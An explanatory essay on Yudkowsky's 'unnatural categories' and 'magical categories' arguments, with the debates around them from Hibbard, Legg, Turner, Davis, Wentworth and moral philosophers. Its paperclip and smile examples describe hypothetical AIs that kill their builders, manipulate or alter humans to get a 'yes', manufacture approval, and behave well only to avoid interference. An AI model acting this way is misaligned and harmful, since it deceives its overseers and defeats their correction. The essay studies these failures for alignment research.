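# Unnatural categories: Yudkowsky's argument that concepts shaped by values are hard to specify

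## What Yudkowsky meant by an unnatural category

An unnatural category is one whose boundary depends sensitively on the values of the person who draws it. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term on 24 August 2008 in a blog post, *Unnatural Categories*, whose examples include "person", "lethal" and "true happiness". The members of a natural category, such as "bird", resemble one another so closely that anyone trying to predict the world has reason to group them. The distinction matters for AI because a machine that learns a value from examples may draw the boundary in the wrong place for cases the examples didn't cover.

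Yudkowsky had co-founded the research organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and worked there on "Friendly AI", meaning an AI with goals that are good for humans. *Unnatural Categories* belongs to a long series of essays. Those from February 2008 dealt with words and how they sort things into categories, and those from July and August dealt mostly with what moral words mean. The post combines the two subjects, and a second post later the same day applied the argument to machine learning, using smiles as the example.

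### Thingspace

Yudkowsky's picture of categories comes from one of the February essays, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*. Thingspace is an imagined space with at least one dimension for every property, so a single point fully describes one object. A robin sits between a virus and an aircraft carrier on the volume axis, and between a hydrogen atom and a galaxy on the mass axis. Its colour, shape and each base of its DNA supply further coordinates. Heavier robins tend to be bigger, so the robin points fall roughly along a line when plotted by mass and volume alone.

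If every bird is mapped in this way, with distances that match how similar birds seem to people, the birds form a cluster. Robins, sparrows and pigeons are near the centre, eagles are a little way off, and penguins and ostriches are further out. Yudkowsky holds that the cluster existed before the category, and that people observed the birds and formed a concept that roughly covers them. No list of properties has to fit every member. "Feathered flying things" leaves out the penguin, but a listener can still use the phrase to find the right cluster, and Yudkowsky considers the objection nitpicking. The map does depend on human judgement in one respect, because people's perception of similarity sets the distances.

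*Unnatural Categories* uses the "blegg" as its stock example of a natural category. A blegg is an imaginary object that is typically blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque. Suppose someone sees a purple, egg-shaped, opaque object and wants to know, before touching it, whether it will bend. Its colour and shape don't entail an answer. The only reason to expect it to bend is that earlier objects with most of these properties did, so the observer has to class the new object with them to make the prediction. This inference works when the category's boundary is drawn closely around a cluster of similar objects, because things inside it then tend to share the properties that nobody has checked yet. A category that included both bleggs and teaspoons would support hardly any predictions. The wish to predict is therefore enough to lead very different observers to much the same category.

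### From poison to personhood

Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons, while carrots, water and oxygen are not. Nobody could sort the six by looking at them; one would have to give each to a human being and see who died. To a first approximation, a substance X is fatally poisonous if and only if giving X to a human Y puts Y into the state "dead". Being a poison is therefore not a local property of the substance, because a category of effects sets the boundary of the category of causes. Living and dead humans may form two tidy clusters in thingspace, while the poisons lie scattered, since substances affect the body in so many ways. Yudkowsky sees nothing unnatural in the category so far, because a simple experiment settles whether something belongs to it.

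Yudkowsky conceded that a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal, and limited the test for poison to metabolic harm from doses too small to do mechanical damage. Commenters objected that water would still count as a poison, since toxicity depends on the dose, and that concentrated oxygen can kill too. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories* reopened the discussion four years later, and a commenter there added that oxygen once caused a major extinction. The objection is right about the list of examples but barely weakens the argument, because "poison" describes a relation between a substance, a dose and a body, and an experiment can still settle whether each combination is poisonous.

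Yudkowsky then considers a case that the easy experiment doesn't settle. Poison P1 withers one kidney. Poison P2 kills nearly all the neurons in the brain but leaves enough of the brainstem to keep the body breathing, as long as a hospital provides nutrition. Most people would call P2 lethal and P1 only dangerous, yet both destroy an organ and leave the body breathing. A doctor who counted only stopped hearts would call neither lethal, and that criterion is just as easy to test. People classify P2 differently from P1 because they care far more about a brain than about a kidney.

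The usual line also has predictive value, because after P2 the victim will never again speak or make a plan, while after P1 life goes on much as before. Yudkowsky claims only that prediction does not fix the line by itself. People also use the line to choose. Someone who must swallow one of the two poisons wants a label that sorts them by how bad the outcome is, so the label depends on that person's utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Whether a poison is red or green is a far more compact property in thingspace, but it is almost no help with the choice.

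Injuries can fall anywhere between the loss of a kidney and the loss of a brain, and Yudkowsky's example from this range is a real patient, Terri Schiavo (the post spells her name "Terry"). Schiavo's heart stopped in 1990, and the lack of oxygen damaged her brain so severely that doctors diagnosed a persistent vegetative state. She breathed unaided but depended on a feeding tube. After years of litigation between her husband and her parents, staff removed the tube under a court order in March 2005, and she died.

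People disagreed about whether Schiavo died in 2005 or whether the person had died fifteen years earlier. A scan can show how much of the cortex is left, and a mirror can show whether a patient or a chimpanzee recognizes itself. Neither result settles whether the patient is a person, or whether removing the feeding tube is murder, unless the disputants already agree that cortex or self-recognition is what counts. The hemlock experiment worked because the meaning of "dead" was settled, which was what people were disputing in Schiavo's case.

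### The definition and its two purposes

Yudkowsky draws on these cases to define an unnatural category as one whose boundary "sensitively depends on the exact values built into your utility function". All categories reflect somebody's interests a little. People who cared nothing for birds might never bother with a word for them, but a slight change in those interests would not affect whether a robin counts as a bird. The category "person" is more sensitive, because a slight change in how much someone values bare biological life, relative to thought and memory, can change whether they count Schiavo as a person.

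Yudkowsky adds that the most unnatural categories tend to be the values themselves. For example, if electrodes constantly stimulate a person's pleasure centre, the resulting state may be very like happiness in most respects that an observer could measure. People who refuse to call it "true happiness" do so because they think it a poor way to live, so asking whether the happiness is "true" is really asking whether it is worth having. Yudkowsky concludes that most terminal values, which are things people want for their own sake and not as a means, eventually turn out to be unnatural categories. The post gives examples but no proof. One general reason to expect this is that people can check whether something they want as a means brings about its end, but they have nothing further to check a terminal value against.

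One reader preferred the name "unstable category" because the boundary shifts with other categories, values and accidents. In MinibearRex's thread, the commenter torekp objected to dividing categories into natural and unnatural, arguing that naturalness comes in degrees and that Yudkowsky's argument probably works with degrees alone. Yudkowsky's wording is compatible with this, since his post calls happiness a "highly" unnatural category.

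Yudkowsky used the term both to catch people who pass off a moral claim as a factual one and to explain a difficulty in building Friendly AI. Someone who declares that Schiavo simply is a person because she has human DNA, or is not one because her cortex has wasted away, is hiding a choice about where to draw the boundary. As Yudkowsky explained in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, thingspace allows an enormous number of boundaries. We can choose among them only by reference to a question we want to answer. If the question is what a DNA test will show, or whether Schiavo can solve a sum, we can use the result to judge whether the boundary was a good one. There is no such check when the question is what to do. Yudkowsky advises doing moral philosophy at that point, while taking account of any relevant facts.

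Yudkowsky denies that this makes unnatural categories worthless or relative. He holds that moral arguments exist to draw and redraw such boundaries, and that when a boundary is part of a terminal value, a good argument clarifies the value and so changes the utility function. He criticizes people who blame technology for the discomfort. Modern medicine produces boundary cases that earlier generations never faced, but those generations could have considered the same cases as thought experiments, and a morality that had no answer already had a problem. He does accept the argument for acting cautiously near the boundary, for instance by treating a being as a person when it is unclear whether it is one.

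### The paperclip example

Yudkowsky illustrates what this means for AI with a goal that has no moral depth. Suppose someone valued paperclips for their own sake, wanted the universe to be full of them, and set out to build a machine with the same goal, a "paperclip maximizer". Yudkowsky argues that building even this machine would be a hard problem.

For people who only use paperclips, the category is fairly natural. If they are unsure about an odd piece of bent wire, they see whether it holds papers together, and if they doubt that the sheets are paper, they try writing on them. People easily agree on these tests because hardly anyone cares about paperclips as such. The tests are not enough for a machine that values paperclips in themselves, because an experiment can show that an object holds ten sheets together but not whether it is the sort of object the builder wanted the universe to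 contain.

The builder shows the machine many paperclips and many other objects, including near misses such as staples and gluesticks. The machine forms a concept from these examples. She tests it on new objects, finds that it sorts them as she would, and makes it the machine's goal. Later the machine becomes vastly more powerful, kills her and the rest of her species, and starts to consider objects that were not in its training, including paperclip shapes the size of molecules. If she had thought of these, she would have agonized over them, as people agonized over Terri Schiavo, and finally decided that they were not real paperclips. But she never thought of them, and all her examples were of ordinary size, so they did not distinguish "this shape" from "this shape at this size". The machine fills the universe with the molecular shapes.

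The machine in this story makes no error about the physical facts, and its concept passed every test. But the tests covered the same range of objects as the lessons, so a perfect score was no evidence of how the machine would classify molecules. Yudkowsky does not spell this out, but a machine that maximizes the number of paperclips will make them smaller than any in the examples, because the same amount of matter yields more paperclips if each one is tiny. The story assumes that the machine's concept ignores size. A learner that kept to the sizes it had seen would have passed the same tests and done what the builder wanted, at least in this respect.

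A comment under the post gives a good explanation of why the same vagueness does so little damage in daily life. People fit their categories to what their surroundings contain, the commenter wrote, so two listeners who understand a word slightly differently will still pick out the same existing things. Two clerks could disagree in principle about molecular paperclips and never find out. If the surroundings change, people can make up new categories. But someone who hands over a goal is asking for things that do not exist yet, and so has to convey the whole concept, including its shades of grey, rather than just the things it covers at present. Bringing up penguins is nitpicking when someone is only trying to point at the birds, but it would be a serious matter if a machine were about to fill a continent with birds.

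### Why "ask me" fails

Yudkowsky ends the post with an obvious fix, which is to have the machine ask the builder whether something is a paperclip and count it if she says yes. His only answer to this proposal is a hint that the trouble lies in "Ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". He most likely means that the new rule replaces the machine's old goal with the goal of making a certain event happen. Each part of the description of that event then plays the direct role in the machine's utility function that "paperclip" played before.

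The machine could "ask" with a question that is misleading, incomprehensible, or addressed to someone half asleep, and if it gains from hearing "yes", it has an incentive to pick the form most likely to produce one. To "say 'Yes'" is to make a sound, which the builder might do after careful thought, under threat, or after the machine has altered her brain. A recording of her voice might count as well. She means only a yes given after careful thought, but her rule does not exclude the other cases.

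One commenter showed why "me" is not the safest of the three, although it looks that way. In the example, a builder identifies himself to the machine by his DNA sequence, coarse brain scans and a record of his life. The machine later meets a rival superintelligence that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps, an idea from a fable Yudkowsky had published two weeks earlier. The rival simulates vast numbers of beings who fit the builder's description but who, on full reflection, desperately want the pebbles sorted. The machine mistakes them for its builder and helps sort the pebbles.

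Another reader proposed that the machine should model the builder's brain molecule for molecule and work out what is right from that. An exact model would exclude impostors who match only a rough description. But the proposal doesn't explain how the machine would work out what is right. A brain holds cravings and mistakes as well as values, and the machine would still need a rule for telling them apart.

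The commenter torekp was more hopeful about the principle. torekp argued that any category an agent finds useful can be constructed from two simpler ones, "this agent" and "utility function", and that an outsider can do this without sharing the agent's values. That seems right, even for unnatural categories, but the outsider must first pick out the correct agent, and the machine in the pebble story picked out the wrong one.

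## Can labelled examples convey such a category? The dispute over smiles

Yudkowsky's second post of 24 August 2008 discussed a proposal that Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had published in a 2001 article called *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward those machines and unhappiness would punish them. Hibbard expected them to love all humans unconditionally.

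In a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because the AI would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, it would recognise faces better than we do.

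### Telling things apart and classifying them

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face, but argues that this ability does not determine how the machine will classify them. A pixel-by-pixel comparison is enough to show that two photographs differ. But a 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, and there is no extra pixel that marks it as a positive example of "smile". The machine has to infer the intended concept from examples that people have labelled, and more than one concept may fit them.

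Yudkowsky gives a small set of training examples and a set of things that the machine meets after it has become superintelligent. Two ways of sorting them agree with every label:

| Things to sort | Labelled in training? | Sorting the builder wants | Another sorting that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Yes | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | Yes | Not a smile | Not a smile |
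| A fourth smile | No | Smile | Smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | No | Not a smile | Smile |
| Two frowns, two cats, two galaxies and two nanofactories | No | Not a smile | Not a smile |

The machine's sorting depends on how it generalizes, and the correct sorting depends on what the builder wants. Yudkowsky adds that someone classifying artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. People reject the molecular smiley because they have a different purpose, which is to tell a powerful machine what to produce. He therefore counts "smile" as an unnatural category when it is that machine's goal.

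### Counting the concepts

An enormous number of concepts could fit a set of examples. If each of the 65,536 pixels is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A concept here is any way of dividing those images into positive and negative ones. Each image can go on either side, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each label rules out only half of the concepts that remain, so the builder would have to label every possible image to single out one concept by labels alone.

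A smaller case shows how labelled examples can fail to settle what a concept includes. Suppose a machine classifies objects by whether they have an upturned mouth, are alive, and are large enough to see. That allows 2^3 = 8 kinds of object and 2^8 = 256 concepts. The builder labels five of the eight kinds. A smiling person counts as a smile, while a frowning person, a boat, a microbe and a speck of dust do not. The unlabelled kinds are a smiling statue, a molecular smiley face, and a microscopic living creature with a smile. A concept can include or exclude each of these, so 2^3 = 8 concepts still fit the labels, and four of them include the molecular smiley. A learner that weights the eight concepts equally has no basis for deciding whether the molecular smiley is a smile.

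Real learners do favour some generalizations over others that fit the same data. This tendency is called inductive bias, and Yudkowsky concludes from the count that learning from labelled examples depends almost entirely on it. In the small case, the simplest rule that fits is "anything with an upturned mouth", so a learner that favours simple rules would adopt it and include the molecular smiley. But if the builder also labels the statue as not a smile, the simplest rule becomes "alive, with an upturned mouth", which excludes the molecular smiley even though the builder never mentioned one.

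In 2024 the AI researcher Alex Turner, commenting under *Magical Categories*, called such counting arguments wrong, or at least irrelevant. He thought Yudkowsky had fallen into a standard trap of statistical learning theory by worrying about how many sortings a learner could represent while being too pessimistic about the ones it tends to choose. This is a good objection to anyone who treats all the concepts that fit the examples as equally likely. Yudkowsky doesn't quite do that, since he says the learner's bias almost entirely determines which concept it learns. But he doesn't measure how often a real learner's bias agrees with human intentions, and this can't be worked out from the number of concepts that fit.

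Later chess programs have also weakened his comparison with chess. He ridiculed the idea, which he said people believed in the 1950s, of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. A commenter pointed out that this worked in the 2020s, citing ChessGPT and the program Stockfish, which now uses a neural network trained on board positions. Turner took this as evidence against the post's central claim. It is weaker evidence about values, because the rules of chess determine who has won, so a builder can produce any number of correctly labelled games, but nobody can produce examples of "good" that way.

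### The tank story and the quality of the examples

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of a wrong generalization with an old story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Their test photographs did not expose the mistake because they had the same difference in weather.

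The story is probably a legend. Yudkowsky says he never found an original source, and the pseudonymous researcher gwern, who searched for one in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, found only versions whose details varied. The earliest clear reference gwern found was in a book from 2000, and another reader produced a version supposedly from 1998. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin recalled, about fifty years later, suggesting that a difference in lighting might explain such a network's success, but his suggestion doesn't establish that it did.

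Better documented cases illustrate the same point. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a friend in Italy who had trained an early neural network to distinguish chorales by Bach from those of music students. Minsky noticed in the scores that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell the two groups apart. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that seemed to be good at detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, until researchers discovered that it was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition.

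In a comment on *Magical Categories*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, blamed the failure in the tank story on the training examples. The researchers had trained a network from scratch on a few photographs that all shared an obvious bias. Legg argued that a superintelligence would take in vast amounts of information from many sources, and so would avoid such mistakes with common categories like happiness. He thought the key to intelligence might be the ability to form reliable deep abstractions. A superintelligent machine might still turn the world into happy faces if someone gave it that goal, but not through confusing smiling faces with happy people. Legg also suspected that engineers could open up the machine's "brain", find its models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, and make those its goals without much difficulty.

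Yudkowsky answered that no single deep abstraction classifies a given thing. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource. He argued that a superintelligence would know that the smile of someone with half their face burned off was an unusual case, but could not infer from this whether to count it as a positive example. Legg admitted that he wasn't sure whether it should count. In Yudkowsky's view, people who call an abstraction "good" are ranking it by how useful it is for some decision. Another commenter sided with Legg, arguing that "mass" is a good abstraction for any observer because it helps predict what will happen, and that "happiness" likewise helps predict what people will do.

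Legg extended this argument to morality. Legg argued that people constantly make moral judgements, in everything from soap operas to political debates to phone calls about a break-up, so a machine surrounded by people must understand their morals to predict their behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that it needs to understand only what people believe to be right and what it could persuade them to believe. If Bob thinks that a locked safe contains a diamond, his belief explains his behaviour whether or not the diamond is there. A machine trying to manipulate people would have no reason to work out what they would consider right if they knew all the facts and had time to think.

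Legg's argument does make the problem much smaller. A machine that already has concepts of faces, people and happiness chooses among the concepts it already uses that fit the labels, and there may be only a few of these, compared with 2^(2^65,536) possible sortings. But "a smile", "a picture of a smile" and "whatever the labeller calls a smile" could all be among them, and an engineer who inspects the machine's internals still has to find out which one the training has selected.

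### Why the right answer seems obvious

Yudkowsky traces Hibbard's confidence to two errors. The first is underestimating the complexity of a concept that people have formed for the sake of its value. Many values help to set the concept's boundary, but people notice only the result, that a molecular smiley is obviously not a smile. The second error, which Yudkowsky calls anthropomorphic optimism, is assuming that a machine would reject an option because a human would. Counting molecular smileys as smiles would be stupid for somebody who wants people to be happy, but a machine that has learned a different concept could do so while pursuing that concept competently. Yudkowsky uses the term "magical categories" for simple words, such as "good", that people expect to convey everything they want the AI to do.

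Examples can also fail because the builder doesn't know how to label a case. Yudkowsky points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it was murder to end Terri Schiavo's life support. Nobody at that time could keep a patient breathing after most of the brain had gone, so the considerations that divide people over Schiavo would not have affected how the pictures were labelled. A molecular smiley is an easier case, since almost any builder who thought of one would reject it at once and could add it to the training data. In Schiavo's case, people would have to settle the moral question before they could choose a label.

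### Human agreement as the teacher

By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition. A 2004 paper of his had proposed that the machine should keep learning what happiness is from human agreement, and that happiness, so defined, should reinforce the rest of its behaviour. He asked Yudkowsky to criticize this version instead. In the email *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) offered to add a footnote about the change but kept the passage from 2001. He saw no important difference between the proposals and thought the older wording was clearer to outsiders. He added that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed on the tank photographs in the same way.

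Three days later Hibbard (2006), in an email also headed *Re: Two draft papers*, gave his best reply. He argued that people constantly depend on one another to classify things in the same way, which is how they know what others mean. A sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. Some cases are ambiguous, and no machine could match every person's judgement, but nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human. Hibbard had originally written of recognizing humans accurately, and he accepted Yudkowsky's correction that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do". His reply therefore does address classification, and the reward for agreement gives the machine a reason to learn the human boundary.

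Yudkowsky objected that a machine rewarded for agreement may act to produce it. In his email he imagined molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", and in 2008 he imagined a horde of things that the machine classifies as programmers, all saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. He had hinted at this problem with the paperclip builder who tells her machine to ask her. The problem concerns what the machine does to get its reward, so it applies even if the machine's concept of happiness matches people's.

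Turner and his critics had much the same disagreement in 2024. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, which resembles Hibbard's later scheme. Turner bet that a language model would classify the molecular smiley correctly, tried one, and reported that it did. Other commenters, including Paul Crowley, objected that a system that aims to please human raters would give the same answer, as long as it was too weak to interfere with the ratings. One of Turner's defenders replied that this assumes the point in dispute, since Turner has long doubted that current training produces systems that aim at reward. Another argued that a model can't reliably please raters unless it has learned where humans draw the boundary.

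The model's answer is evidence that a machine can learn where people draw this line. The evidence is modest, because people had been discussing molecular smileys online for well over a decade and the model may have picked up the accepted answer from them. Even so, it counts against part of *Magical Categories*, which describes the real problem as "communication", meaning the conveying of boundaries that no training data can fully mark out. Crowley's side of the argument holds that the difficulty is whether the machine will act on a boundary it has learned, and the model's answer is little evidence about that.

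### A perfect concept of the wrong thing

Yudkowsky also argues that Hibbard's original plan would fail even if the machine learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the plan would seem to work. Once it had advanced technology, it could tear off a human face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies, each of which would count as a smile. Even if Legg is right that a superintelligence would not confuse smiles with happiness, the plan is no safer, because the machine would know the difference and still pursue smiles.

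One commenter thought that the machine would be deceptive even while it behaved well. The programmers' smiles would be very few compared with those it could manufacture later, so its main reason to please the programmers would be to keep them from interfering. Another commenter was surprised that Yudkowsky had spent so long on classification, since people can already tell happy humans from unhappy ones pretty well, and thought it harder to decide what the machine should maximize. That seems a fair criticism of his emphasis. Better learning wouldn't make smiles a good goal, even if "smile" were as natural a category as "bird".

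### Noticing when a concept splits

If the examples can't cover every later case, a machine might at least notice when it meets one they don't settle. Franklin and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, make a similar proposal. They argue that outside mathematics, human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. When the world changes and the features separate, they call it "model splintering". Before the twentieth century, for example, a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together, so people could define death as the heart stopping. A police AI that still used this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

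Franklin and colleagues define concept extrapolation as extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They call it value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or a value. It is needed even in simple tasks. A classifier trained on wolves in snow and foxes on grass may learn only to separate white from green. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end tended to ignore the coin and keep running right when researchers moved it. Franklin and colleagues recommend that machines continue to learn after deployment and that policymakers encourage tests on data that differ markedly from the training data.

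This fits Yudkowsky's example well. The training pictures show an upturned mouth, a living face and a happy person together, while the molecular smiley has only the mouth. But Franklin and colleagues define a goal more than a method for reaching it. The instruction to preserve as much meaning as possible does not settle a case like Schiavo's, where people disagree about which part of the meaning is important.

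A classifier can fail to detect that a case is unfamiliar. A commenter under *Magical Categories* suggested a classifier that puts unfamiliar cases in a third group and refers them to a human, then described a machine that has trained on black points and sorts them by position alone. If an orange point appears among them, and its colour matters to the builder, the machine will class it with its black neighbours instead of referring it to a human.

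## Do categories drawn by values have a pattern that others can learn?

The classifier that overlooked the orange point's colour measured similarity by position alone. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), the essayist Zack M. Davis argues that a person's values determine which properties to compare and how much weight each one gets. Once these are set, he argues, the best category is still a compact cluster, and the data determine its boundary. If he is right, a category like "poison" does have a pattern, and someone with different values could learn it by first learning what to compare.

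### Choosing what to compare

Poisons differ widely in their chemistry but are alike in their effects on human health. Which substances count as poisons depends on whose health matters. Theobromine, a compound in chocolate, is harmless to people in ordinary amounts but can kill a dog, so a vet would group the same substances differently.

Davis measures how good a category is by how much it improves a guess. Suppose someone picks a whole number from 1 to 8, with each equally likely, and someone else has to guess it. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 4.5. The squared differences between 4.5 and the eight numbers add up to 42, so the expected squared error is 42/8 = 5.25.

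If the guesser learns that the number is odd, it must be 1, 3, 5 or 7. The best guess becomes 4, the squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the expected error is 5. The expected error is also 5 if the number is even. If the guesser learns that the number is between 1 and 4, the best guess is 2.5 and the expected error falls to 1.25. The expected error is the same if the number is between 5 and 8. Each fact rules out half of the numbers, but the second is far more useful to someone who wants to know how big the number is.

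A variation that is not in Davis's essay reverses the ranking. Suppose the numbers are labels on eight substances, the even-numbered substances are lethal, and death is scored as 1 and survival as 0. For a substance picked at random, the best guess is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Learning whether the label is odd or even removes the error, while learning whether it is 1–4 or 5–8 leaves the error unchanged because two of the four substances in each half are lethal.

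| What the guesser learns | Expected squared error for size | Expected squared error for death |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| Odd or even | 5 | 0 |
| 1–4 or 5–8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The lethal substances are scattered along the number line but all fall at a single point on the scale from survival to death. Davis likewise wrote in a later discussion of his essay that if only parity matters, 2 is more like 12,342 than like 3. The choice of feature therefore determines which things count as similar.

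Some categories remain useful when what people care about changes. Davis imagines a factory that sorts bleggs from "rubes", which score low on blueness and egg shape and, unlike bleggs, contain no vanadium. Telling someone which kind an object is cuts the expected error about its properties from about 13.63 to 1.38, while a category with a deliberately crooked boundary cuts it only to 4.12. If nobody cares about blueness, the error starts at 6.94 and falls to 0.69 with the original boundary and 1.81 with the crooked one. This is a good way to make Yudkowsky's distinction precise. "Blegg" is natural because the same boundary does best under many different weightings of the properties, while the best way to divide the eight substances depends on whether one cares about size or death.

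Davis also claims that people who bend a boundary for motives other than prediction are deceiving others. For example, if the factory pays $2 for a blegg and $1 for a rube, an engineer with a stake in the supplier might stretch "blegg" to cover more objects, which has the same effect as lying about those objects.

On Davis's account, a builder who can convey that human health is what matters does not have to label every chemical. But she still has to convey it, and Davis accepts that the relevant properties may themselves be complicated features that a mind with different values would have no reason to pick out. His example is the molecular smiley, which resembles a human smile by the standards of a classifier's curve detector but not by the standards of human morality. Health is fairly easy to convey because people can mostly agree on how to measure it. The mathematics doesn't help when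 people disagree about which properties matter, as they did over Terri Schiavo. Davis makes the same point about a dispute over whether a meat substitute counts as meat, where one side cares more about taste and the other about texture.

### A fixed stock of concepts

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that values have less freedom than this to shape concepts. He objects to treating the dimensions of thingspace as given, since finding useful features is most of the problem. In his view, a good concept summarizes everything one member can tell us about another. Examining an oak helps us predict the next tree by teaching us about trees in general, so someone who already knew all the general facts would learn nothing about the next tree from the oak. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would form because it summarizes the world efficiently in this way.

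Wentworth expects these concepts to come in a roughly discrete set. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface might have no concept of a tree, but it would not form a slightly different concept instead. Its values determine which concepts it uses from the set, without changing the set itself. If human concepts all come from this set, Wentworth argues, we can define them precisely without a detailed model of human values. That would contradict Yudkowsky, who argues that unnatural categories shift with small changes in a person's values.

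Another participant doubted that the stock of concepts is discrete. The best palette for compressing a picture of a dog to 100 colours changes slightly with the measure of error, the algorithm and the angle of the photograph, and the participant suggested that concepts might vary in the same way. Wentworth replied with a diagram of points in six clumps. Different algorithms might find six clusters, or three, or two, and would disagree a little about the edges, but they would not find a continuous range of groupings between six clusters and one.

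The reply is convincing about typical members but much less so about the edges, where Wentworth concedes that small differences remain. These differences are harmless when two people talk about trees, but they could matter a great deal when a machine maximizes something, because the easiest way to produce more of a thing may be to make examples at the edge of the category, as with molecular paperclips.

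Wentworth thinks that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are probably natural abstractions. He first put about 70% on this and the general hypothesis that such abstractions exist both being true, and later raised the figure to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so widely between cultures. For example, people in many societies may share the concept of liberty while disagreeing about how much security to give up for it. A machine that had the concept would therefore know, in Davis's terms, which properties to compare but not their weights.

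One objector distinguished two meanings of the claim that human values are a natural abstraction. A learner that studied modern humans would probably arrive at a concept of what they value, as Legg expected, but one that studied the whole universe, animals, or even medieval people would not arrive at modern human values. This seems right, but it barely weakens the claim that others can learn the category, since anyone teaching a machine human values can give it data about humans. It is a reason to doubt that a machine would find those values just by understanding the universe well enough. The objector also feared that a machine would end up valuing some odd mixture of the concepts it had learned, since humans did not simply adopt a goal like avoiding predators. Others answered that people get most of their values from their culture, and that developers control a machine's data far more closely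 than evolution controlled the data humans learn from.

### Can an outsider go on to new cases?

Philosophers had argued about a similar question, without reference to AI, since at least 1981. That year, John McDowell wrote about outsiders who don't share an evaluative outlook and try to learn its terms from neutral descriptions of the things those terms cover. Most philosophers accept that two actions can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, a relation called supervenience. McDowell pointed out that even so, the actions a moral term covers could still have nothing non-moral in common. If they don't, an outsider could study many cruel acts and still be unable to tell whether the next act was cruel.

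Simon Blackburn gave the name "shapelessness" to the idea that the things an evaluative word covers share no similarity that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which Pekka Väyrynen discusses in *Shapelessness in Context*, include kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt, and carelessly leaving a person off a guest list. A spinal tap may hurt more than these, but it is not cruel. Simon Kirchin gives the example of refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it. Refusing might be cruel, or it might be kind if her teeth are at risk, but sharing the chocolate might be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings.

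One could always describe cruelty by listing every possible cruel act in full detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists generally agree that such a list is not a moral principle, because it is enormous, includes irrelevant details and explains nothing. It would also be useless to a learner who had seen only twenty of the acts on it.

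In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) begin with how descriptive facts change moral judgements. We think someone was wrong to break a promise, then right when we learn that this saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that it cost many more lives. Their reply to McDowell's side rests partly on how people learn, as Peter Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People learn a word from finitely many cases, yet they go on to apply it correctly to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the cases must share a pattern which the learners have picked up, since it would otherwise be incredible for people to apply the word so consistently. The pattern may be very complicated, and it may be a list of alternatives, as with games, where some share one feature and others share another.

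Tsu collects four objections to the argument from learning. Jay Garfield argued that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, and nobody has stated one even for "game". This objection is not very persuasive, because people recognize ungrammatical sentences long before they can state the rule. Two more objections come from theories of how concepts work. Eleanor Rosch found in experiments that people take longer to recognize that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they learn the features of typical members and not something common to all. John Horty explains people's competence with concepts by defaults such as "birds fly", which they drop when they hear that the bird is a penguin. Either theory would undermine the claim that every member of a category shares a feature. But neither shows that an outsider couldn't learn the category, because a cluster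 with typical members near the centre is still a pattern, and so is a set of defaults with known exceptions.

McDowell's own answer is harder to rebut. He says people extend a word in the same way because they share a form of life, including their interests, feelings, sense of humour and sense of what resembles what. Tsu describes an old man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, while a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not see why they were pious. The argument from finite learning is compatible with this account. It shows that learners with human reactions can generalize from a few cases, but their shared reactions may supply most of what the examples leave out. In machine learning terms, the pattern may be simple only for a learner with the right inductive bias.

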